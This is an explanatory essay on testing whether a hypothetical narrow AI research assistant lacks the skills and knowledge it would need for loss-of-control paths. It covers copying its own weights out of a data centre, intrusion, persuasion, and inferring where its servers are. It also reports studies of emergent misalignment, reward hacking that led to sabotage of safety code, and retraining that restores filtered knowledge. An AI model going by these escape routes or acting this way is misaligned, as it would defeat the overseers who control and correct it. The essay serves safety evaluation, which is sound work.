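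A lack of self-copying skill is probably a better safeguard to rely on than a lack of intrusion skill. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents inside AI companies, where a system may have permission to change the company's code, its infrastructure and perhaps the software that trains and evaluates the system. If Alder had access to the storage that holds its own weights, it could copy itself without breaking into anything. Path 1 would then need only planning and self-copying, so a lack of intrusion skill would no longer block it.

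The company decides to exclude all five skills and sets a ceiling for each.

| Excluded skill | Invented ceiling |
|---|---|
| Long-range planning | Finishes fewer than 1% of projects that take a skilled person a month |
| Computer intrusion | Takes control of fewer than 5% of practice networks that take a professional a day |
| Self-copying | Succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts to copy its weights out of a mock data centre and run them elsewhere |
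| Persuasion | Shifts people's opinions at most one percentage point more than a one-page leaflet does |
| Training better AI | Finds no method that cuts the cost of training a model 100 times larger by more than 2% |

Testing a low ceiling takes many attempts. To be 95 percent confident that a success rate is below 5 percent, an evaluator needs 59 independent attempts with no successes. For a rate below 1 percent, the evaluator needs 299. If a month-long project takes 160 hours, 299 different projects represent almost 48,000 hours of skilled work. A company that can't do this much testing has to accept a higher ceiling or less confidence.

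The calculation also treats each skill as either present or absent. But a very persuasive system might need less skill at planning, and people or software around the model can supply a skill it lacks.

### Where the two lists overlap

Planning is on both the list of skills Alder needs and the list of skills it must lack. The company hopes to separate the two kinds of planning by project length, so Alder must be able to handle 16-hour projects but not month-long ones. But an assistant that finishes half of its 16-hour projects will probably finish some longer ones too, and people who want more research from it will want to raise the limit. If Alder can plan well over long periods, the company has to show that Alder lacks three other skills: persuasion, training better AI, and either intrusion or self-copying.

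Safety research can also require some knowledge of persuasion and intrusion. Carlsmith accepts that alignment research covers a wider and more dangerous range of topics, including human psychology, game theory and computer security, than narrower kinds of science do. The company could avoid much of this by limiting Alder's evaluations to subjects such as arithmetic, grammar and factual recall, but it would lose Alder's help with evaluations of deception, which are among those safety researchers most want. Carlsmith thinks the extra risk of using AI on these topics is worth taking, partly because models trained on ordinary internet text have already been exposed to them.

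The overlap in machine-learning engineering is harder to avoid. Alder has to be able to train and modify small models, but path 3 requires it to be unable to train better ones. A threshold could separate these two abilities only if small experiments need different skills from frontier research or if their results don't carry over to larger models.

Carlsmith's account of alignment research helps with the first possibility. He sorts research by how people can check it. In "number go up" work, people check whether a score has improved. Some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model cheats, is like this, and so is much of the research that makes AI more capable. An assistant good at this work proposes a change, tests it and keeps what raises the score. If someone replaces the measure of cheating with a measure of general ability, the same assistant can start on path 3.

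"Normal science" requires an assistant to form hypotheses, interpret results and choose the next experiment. Most of Alder's interpretability work belongs here. Carlsmith has the impression that parts of capabilities research draw on the same skills. Conceptual research best avoids this overlap. It needs little engineering, so an assistant could in principle do it without being able to train models. But people have no experiment or proof to settle whether the work is right, and Carlsmith considers them comparatively poor at judging it. Alder therefore shouldn't do conceptual research, because it falls outside the subtasks Mateusz would allow.

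Carlsmith does find that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. He makes an exception for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. If ordinary pre-training turned out to produce models that scheme against people, researchers would have to try different forms of it, which could be very expensive. For Alder's work, a threshold based on the size of experiments looks more promising than one based on type of skill.

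### Whether small experiments can improve large models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 chips, which is what Alder has. About half would also have been possible with no more arithmetic operations than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

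The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of the 36. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One of Alder's routine experiments could therefore use three times as much computing as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

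Barnett's figures cover only published work, and they leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea helps large models. The computing power used to develop innovations has also been growing. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100 chips, far more than Alder has. But Barnett adds that researchers short of computing power would probably find cheaper ways to experiment.

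*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides better evidence for a threshold. It concludes that the benefit of some innovations depends on scale. An important innovation may look modest in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognise it until they have used a lot of computing power. Alder might find such a method and never learn its value, though someone with more chips could still try it.

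*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this idea mathematically. The usual model of progress is

C = A · T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T, here, the computing power used for training. Better algorithms always help in this model. In an extreme alternative, they help only as long as T is greater than A. A system that kept improving its algorithms on a fixed set of chips would then soon stop gaining anything. But the same appendix suggests that a system in this position might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs. The limit would hold back a system that kept looking for large-scale methods, and might not hold back one that adapted.

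*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence on whether small experiments show what works at the frontier. They may reveal little, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve their methods. An assistant can also get more out of each experiment by thinking about it for longer. *TasteVal* (2026) expresses research judgement as a multiplier on computing power, and finds that the multiplier for Claude Opus 5 rises as the model generates more text while it works. In one set-up, the software made the model keep working while an experiment ran. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the results that would make it stop an experiment early. Limiting Alder to eight chips for its experiments wouldn't limit how much it thought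 about them.

The company also has to decide what counts as training better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy: AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This describes the danger well, but anyone who waits to observe it will find out too late. Alder's invented ceiling is easier to test in advance. Engineers would take the best training methods Alder found on small models and try them on models 100 times larger. If the small models had 3 billion parameters, the larger ones would have 300 billion, and few organisations can afford to train models of that size. If Alder exceeded the ceiling, the test would also have produced a better way to train large models.

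One can therefore state a threshold between small experiments and frontier training, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a good research assistant to stay below it. Unless Alder passes that test, the company would have to block path 3 by limiting Alder's chips and having people approve its experiments. These measures restrict what Alder is allowed to do, so they can't support an inability argument.

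### Paths that nobody listed

Even if Alder stayed below all five ceilings, the result would cover only the three paths in its specification. Suppose Alder reports that a new safety test works when it doesn't, and a company releases a dangerous model because of the report. Alder might have made a mistake or cheated, but both take only the skills it needs for its job, so no set of excluded skills blocks this path. Carlsmith warns that people may not get a second try after a serious flaw in the evidence that a system is safe. The best defence is for other researchers to check Alder's results, and this doesn't depend on how narrow Alder is.

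The method's greatest weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Better tests make the company more confident that each listed path is blocked, but they don't reveal paths it forgot to list.

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing face the same problem and have several ways of searching for hazards. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The calculation with Alder's three paths is a small example. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees for loss of control because the method traces accidents to the failure of individual parts and misses dangerous interactions between parts that work. They also considered giving each step of a scenario a probability. Analysts can do this for cyberattacks, where they have a standard catalogue of methods and decades of records. For loss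 of control, there is no agreed way to divide a path into steps, and there are no past catastrophes to base the probabilities on.

One of the methods they chose is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that could be unsafe, for example because someone fails to act, acts when they shouldn't, or acts at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action or failure to act.

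For Alder, one control action is a reviewer's decision to stop an experiment. The reviewer might never see the warning, or might see it only after the experiment has finished. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes timing as a particular difficulty because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it, and notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. Carlucci and colleagues similarly question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast coding agents act, a question that a list of Alder's skills would not prompt.

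*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to a published safety argument and finds that it can identify causes a less structured analysis may miss. The paper suggests using STPA to check what capability thresholds leave out. This would be sensible for Alder, but it wouldn't guarantee a complete list. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably find different hazards in the same material. The method does record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them.

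The company could use this disagreement to estimate how many threat paths are missing, by having two teams list paths separately. Suppose one team finds 12 paths and the other finds 10, with six in common, for a total of 16. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 paths, four of them still missing. This method assumes that the teams search independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. Two teams that had read the same papers would tend to overlook the same paths, which would make the estimate too low.

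## Testing whether skill carries over to new fields

Alder's specification treats each skill as if it could change independently of the others. The company wants an assistant that is excellent at running experiments on small models but poor at persuasion and intrusion, which is possible only if research training doesn't also improve those two skills. An evaluator can look for evidence by examining existing models' scores, training a model in one field and testing it in others, and measuring how much training a model needs to learn something new. The last method costs the most and is the most informative about Alder.

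### Correlations between benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as pairs from the same category. If scores follow a bell curve and 0.73 is an ordinary correlation between them, a model two standard deviations above average at research would have less than a 2 percent chance of being below average on another given benchmark, which would make a narrow assistant very unusual by this measure.

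Researchers summarise such correlations with factor analysis, or with a close relative called principal component analysis. Both look for a few hidden quantities that account for most of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With four benchmarks, the share is 92.5 percent if r is 0.9 and still 25 percent if the benchmarks are unrelated, so a share means little without the number of benchmarks behind it.

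Published analyses disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three together explained 82 percent of the variation, although the statistical fit was poor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation among 77 models, and three components explained about 97 percent.

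Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation in scores. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored higher on the second component if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

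More recent studies haven't settled the matter. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed four benchmarks over time. One component explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The drop might reflect growing specialisation, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm it. The *ADELE technical blog* takes such conflicting results as a sign that the test sets don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as covering most of the relevant abilities.

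It is also unclear what a general factor represents. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores best. About 40 percent of the variation in scores was associated with model size. Many entries were altered copies of a few base models, so the leaderboard provides much less evidence than the same number of independent models would. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor analyses of this kind mistake model size for a capability. Release dates have a similar effect because, as Krakauer points out, later models are better at everything than early ones.

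Scores in two fields can correlate strongly even if skill in one doesn't carry over to the other. Suppose practice in mathematics never improves persuasion, or vice versa, and every developer doubles its training data for both each year. The two scores will rise together and correlate almost perfectly. If a developer then doubled only the mathematics data, its model would get better at mathematics but no more persuasive.

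Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation of the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve performance on all of them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

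How much this applies to Alder depends on how the company makes it. If the company starts from a general-purpose model and removes skills, the correlations suggest that the original model was good at persuasion and intrusion too, so the company has a lot to remove. If the company trains Alder from scratch on restricted data, the correlations provide almost no evidence about it, because these studies didn't measure models of that kind.

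An evaluator can use Alder's research scores to predict how an ordinary model with similar scores would do in other fields. A narrow assistant should score far below that prediction. If Alder scores close to it, the evaluator has reason to doubt the company's claim of narrowness before any expensive testing begins.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Transfer is improvement in one field caused by training in another. To measure it, researchers train a model in a single field and test it in other fields before and after the training. The model's size and original training data stay the same, so they can't explain any change in its scores.

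Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating complete solutions written by a larger model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

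| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

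Both copies learned mathematics, and both became far better at planning, which they had not been trained to do. But the copy that imitated solutions got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried their skill over to other fields more consistently.

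They summarise transfer as a ratio. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains, (new score − old score) / old score, and then divide the average for the other field by the average for mathematics. The reinforcement-learning copy gets 79.6 percent for reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the relative gain is large because the starting score was very low. Without that test, the ratio is about 15 percent. An evaluator who wants to know whether Alder has picked up a particular skill should look at the score on each test.

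The difference between the two training methods may also be less clear than it seems. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method that retrains a model on its own earlier attempts at problems. Training on mathematics this way improved every programming and instruction-following score in the comparison, and fine-tuning on the model's successful attempts improved them more. So imitation isn't always harmful, and the harm may come from imitating a different model. Training on programming had mixed effects on mathematics, lowering one competition score by 1.8 points and raising two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

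In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. The six fields were mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and reading tables. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose readily after training in other fields. Scores in logic, simulation and reading tables rose little unless the model trained on those fields directly. Scores on harder tests also rose less, even in mathematics, programming and science.

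Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pre-training. A model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helps it use what it learned. They also found that specialising in harder mathematics problems gave better results in competition mathematics than training on the full range, but scores on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, were 9.2 points lower.

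Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model, using 5,000 problems from each of four fields. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
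| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did. But mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training. Transfer between two fields can be much stronger in one direction than the other, so an evaluator has to test it in the direction they care about.

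GPQA, the science test, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The model started at around 10 percent, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and after mathematics training it scored 19.6 percent, which is still below the guessing rate. It could have gained those nine points just by learning to answer in the right form. Base models are particularly likely to improve this way because they haven't yet learned to follow instructions, and the same effect may explain part of the huge gain in planning that Huan and colleagues found.

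The order of training matters too. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one that stopped after science, while a model trained on mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher. A test of Alder's skills therefore goes out of date whenever the company trains Alder on something else.

Most of these tests consist of exam questions, whereas Alder would mostly run commands on a computer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. After reinforcement learning on terminal commands alone, its score for predicting terminal responses rose by 14.2 points. Its prediction scores for software engineering and web search, which this training did not include, rose by 11.5 and 11.8 points, about four fifths as much. An intruder needs to be able to predict what a command will do, though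 breaking into a network takes much more than that.

For persuasion, the nearest evidence comes from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model in one simulated social setting at a time. Practice at haggling in one marketplace carried over to a similar one, raising the model's score there from 0.174 to 0.491. But practice at arranging calendar meetings made it worse at haggling and at job interviews.

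None of these experiments trained a model on AI research and then tested it on persuasion or intrusion, so none answers the company's question. The pattern that Cheng and colleagues found is still worrying. If training in other fields mostly helps in fields covered in pre-training, the excluded skills most likely to improve are those that people write about a lot. The internet has a great deal on persuasion and computer security, and much less on copying a model's weights out of a data centre.

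### The cost of learning a new skill

A transfer experiment measures what a model can do when its training stops. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that such skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer a general ability to learn when a person plays it well, but we can't infer the same from a chess program's skill.

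Chollet's own measure, efficiency in acquiring skills, averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, but at its core is a ratio:

efficiency ≈ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

A system scores well if it masters tasks very different from anything it has met, starting from little knowledge and using few examples.

Learning speed matters for narrowness because two assistants under the same skill ceiling can pose very different risks. Suppose two assistants each succeed at 3 percent of intrusion tasks, but one needs 100 worked examples to reach 30 percent and the other needs 100,000. Both are below Alder's ceiling of 5 percent, but only the slow learner is narrow in the sense required for a safety argument, because anyone who can collect 100 examples could make the fast learner dangerous in an afternoon. A very fast learner might not need retraining if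 it can pick up the skill from a manual it reads while working.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to test this kind of learning. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to find out by trial what its actions do and how to win, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, frontier systems scored below 1 percent. Later models may do much better, so an evaluator would have to run the benchmark on the model the company uses to make Alder.

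The software around the model also affects how well the system learns, because a system that keeps poor track of its own trials can't learn much from them. An evaluator who tested Alder only with plain software could underestimate how fast it learns.

The games are abstract and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that a model could learn persuasion or intrusion as quickly. Developers can also train their models on similar games, so a high score may reflect practice rather than an ability to learn new things, which is Chollet's complaint. Still, if the company built Alder on a model that learned unfamiliar games quickly, Alder's inexperience in a field would be little reason to think it couldn't learn that field during a project.

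The company could deal with this by requiring Alder to stay below each ceiling even after a set amount of training. For example, the specification could require that Alder take control of fewer than 5 percent of practice networks even after training on 500 worked examples.

### A protocol for Alder

One experiment can measure both how far Alder's research training carries over and how quickly Alder learns. The company first saves a copy of the model it will train into Alder. This copy, the untrained baseline, has the same pre-training as Alder but none of the research training.

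1. **Choose the held-out fields.** The evaluator picks some fields close to Alder's work and some far from it, and includes the excluded skills or harmless stand-ins for them. The evaluator also searches the research training data for these fields, because a field that appears there isn't held out.
2. **Measure the distance.** The evaluator estimates how different each field is from Alder's training and records the estimate before any testing.
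3. **Set a training budget.** Alder and the starting model get the same examples, computing power and number of attempts.
4. **Compare the two models.** Both take every test with the same tools, once without examples and once after using the budget. Beforehand, both learn the required answer format from unrelated questions, so that neither loses marks for form.

Distance is the hardest of these to measure. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to compute it. The researchers write the solution to each task as a small program, drawn as a network of connected steps, and measure how much that program differs from the most similar ones in the training set. This works for tasks such as searching the web and saving the results to a file. Nobody has a comparable way to write down a persuasive conversation, so for some fields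 the evaluator would have to ask specialists how much knowledge and method the tasks share with Alder's work.

How alike two fields look can be a poor guide to whether skill will carry over between them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one simulated world and tested them in others. Agents that had practised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better at household tasks than agents that had practised shopping on a website.

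The next table shows invented results for Alder. Each score is the percentage of 200 tasks completed. Distance from the training runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Held-out field | Distance | Starting model, no examples | Alder, no examples | Starting model, 500 examples | Alder, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing websites | 0.2 | 30 | 52 | 45 | 70 |
| Breaking into practice networks | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
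| Designing chemistry experiments | 0.6 | 24 | 26 | 31 | 34 |
| Negotiating prices | 0.9 | 18 | 19 | 24 | 46 |

Research training carried over strongly to website repair, where Alder beats the starting model by 22 points without examples. This is unsurprising because Alder does so much programming. In chemistry, Alder is only 2 points ahead without examples and 3 points ahead with them. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size on 200 tasks, so there is no sign of transfer or faster learning in chemistry. If the results were similar in every field, the company would have good evidence that Alder is narrow.

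Without any training on negotiation, Alder and the starting model are only a point apart. With 500 examples, Alder gains 27 points and the starting model gains 6. Research training seems to have made Alder much quicker to learn a skill that has little to do with research. The field's distance from research didn't predict this. An evaluator who stopped at chemistry, or who tested negotiation only without training, would have concluded that the effects of research training disappear as fields get further away.

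The intrusion results are the most serious. Without examples, Alder succeeded in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4 percent. That is below the 5 percent ceiling, but it is consistent with a true rate of about 7 percent, so even this test doesn't establish that Alder meets the specification. After 500 examples, Alder succeeds 21 percent of the time, so it fails the specification if the specification includes the training budget.

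Comparing Alder with the starting model shows what the research training changed, which helps the company decide what to do next. It doesn't establish whether Alder is narrow. If the starting model had also reached 21 percent, the research training wouldn't explain Alder's score, but that score would still be far above the ceiling.

Training a model to break into networks is itself risky. The company would have to do it on isolated computers and delete the trained copies afterwards. For the most dangerous skills, it might use a harmless stand-in, but then it wouldn't know how closely the stand-in is related to the dangerous skill.

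### When the held-out field isn't new

The protocol keeps the held-out fields out of Alder's research training, but it can't keep them out of pre-training. Pre-training on millions of web pages exposes a model to many negotiations. Epoch AI runs into the same problem when it considers testing its general factor on an unusual benchmark. Outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

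Contamination makes it hard to explain a gain. Alder may have learned to negotiate from the 500 examples, or fine-tuning on them may have uncovered an ability it already had. Cheng and colleagues investigated this question by giving models repeated attempts at each problem. On competition mathematics, their trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the original when each had a few attempts, but the original had caught up by 64 attempts. The original could already solve those problems occasionally, and training had mostly made it more reliable. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pre-training data, the trained models solved puzzles that their originals didn't. Cheng and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend heavily on settings such as how randomly the model chooses words.

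The evaluator could likewise give Alder's starting model, say, 100 attempts at each negotiation. If the model sometimes negotiates very well, it probably had the ability from the beginning.

The evaluator could also invent a field. They could write the rules of a fictional computer network, with its own commands and weak points, and count how many examples Alder needs before it can break into it. Alder can't have read about this network, but general knowledge of computers would still help it, so this approach reduces contamination without removing it. A company that filters its pre-training data has more control over what the model has read.

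The explanation makes little difference to the inability argument, because 500 examples are enough either way. It matters more when the company tries to fix the problem. If Alder already had the skill, the company has to remove it from the starting model. If Alder learned it from the examples, there may be nothing to remove except its ability to learn, which it probably needs for research.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

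Training in one field can also change how a model behaves in others without teaching it anything new. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security holes the user didn't know about. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, or said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. When the training requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the effect didn't appear. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what the code implied about its author's intentions.

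In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is closer to Alder's situation. It describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. They then behaved badly in ways nobody had trained, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research. Alder would also learn from automatically scored tasks and might find ways to cheat on them.

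These findings concern a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. GPT-4o could presumably have written malicious advice before the fine-tuning, so the experiment is no evidence that research training would teach Alder to persuade people. But the narrow training data did change the model's behaviour broadly. This weakens one of the original reasons for wanting a narrow assistant, which was that a system with few tasks is less likely to behave in ways nobody foresaw.

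The company should therefore add questions about unrelated subjects to the protocol and ask both Alder and the starting model these questions after every round of training. It should also check the code Alder writes for its experiments, since a model that answers every question politely might still sabotage its research.

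## Testing what the assistant knows about the world and about itself

Every threat path in Alder's specification requires knowledge as well as skill. To copy its weights to another computer, Alder would have to know that it has weights and where the company stores them. To talk someone into giving it money, it would have to know something about people and how organisations approve payments. However well a chess engine plays, it can't work against its owner, because nothing in it represents an owner or the computer it runs on.

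A developer could therefore try to keep an assistant harmless by keeping it ignorant. Ignorance is fairly easy to test, since asking a question takes much less work than staging a month-long project. But it is also easier to overcome than a lack of skill. Reading about lockpicking once probably won't teach someone to pick a lock, but they can use a door code as soon as they hear it.

A model that fails to answer a question may be in any of four positions:

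- Nothing in its training taught it the fact, so the knowledge is absent.
- It has the knowledge but doesn't volunteer it, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse such questions.
- It can infer the fact from other things it knows.
- It can look the fact up with a search tool.

An inability argument requires that the assistant does not have the knowledge, cannot infer it and cannot get it through any tool. Each condition needs a different test.

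### Question batteries

The usual way to measure knowledge is a battery, a large set of questions on one subject, often with four answers to choose from. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

so an evaluator can estimate k as (4s − 1)/3. A score of 25 percent then means that the model knows nothing.

Models rarely guess at random, though. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless biology related to biological weapons. From that score, the formula would estimate that 28 percent of the answers were known, even though the rule uses no biology.

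The multiple-choice test has two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other removes the choices from the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The model can't compare answers in this version, so tricks such as looking for the odd one out don't help it.

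Even a chance-level score on the whole battery is weak evidence about whether the model knows any single fact. On 868 questions, a score of exactly 25 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the model might still know around 30 of the answers. That hardly matters if the worry is general expertise in virology, but it matters a great deal if one of the 30 is the password to the machine that holds Alder's weights. An evaluator should list such facts individually and ask about each in many different wordings.

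### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether leaving a subject out of a language model's training data keeps the model from learning about it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The full filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it rates as too close to the subject. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

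In the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 percent of the total. In a shorter final stage, they filtered one model's data the same way, but for another model they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the term list alone would have removed.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when the prompt included no answer choices. When the prompt included them, the filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated by circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

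Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice tests, but filtering held up better under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on scientific papers about the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, on about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained no specialized biology, undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The circuit-broken models evidently still had the knowledge that the filtered models mostly lacked.

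An evaluator can test whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it by retraining the model a little on unrelated text. If this brings the answers back, the knowledge was already in the model.

Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms. They suggest that the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good material, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Material is much easier to find for subjects such as office procedure, on which anyone can collect free text.

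The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given the abstract.

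They note that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, so the model adds little to what that person can do. This is reassuring about human misuse, but not about the assistant acting on its own, because then the assistant itself would be reading the pages.

The experiment has other limits. The models were small, had no training in conversation, and were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. They also point out that attacks like theirs can only show the minimum knowledge that can be recovered, since a cleverer attack might recover more.

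For a narrow assistant, the most important limit of filtering is that it may work only for some kinds of knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Knowledge of people probably falls between the two, because it includes many precise facts but they are spread across novels, news, letters, forum posts and nearly everything else that people write. A filter for human motives would therefore leave very little to train on, whereas the filter for virology removed about a twelfth of the documents.

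### Facts that a model can work out

Filtering also checks documents one at a time, but a model can combine information from several. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can infer a fact that their training data only imply. In one experiment, the training documents gave distances between familiar cities and an unnamed city, which the model could then identify as Paris. A filter for documents that identify the city would have removed none of them.

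The models in these experiments often failed, especially the smaller ones on more complicated inferences. But an inability argument has to account for the times when a model succeeds, and for more capable successors. Suppose Alder's company removes every mention of the country where its servers are. If Alder can still see when staff submit jobs and on which dates nobody does, it may be able to work out the time zone and the public holidays.

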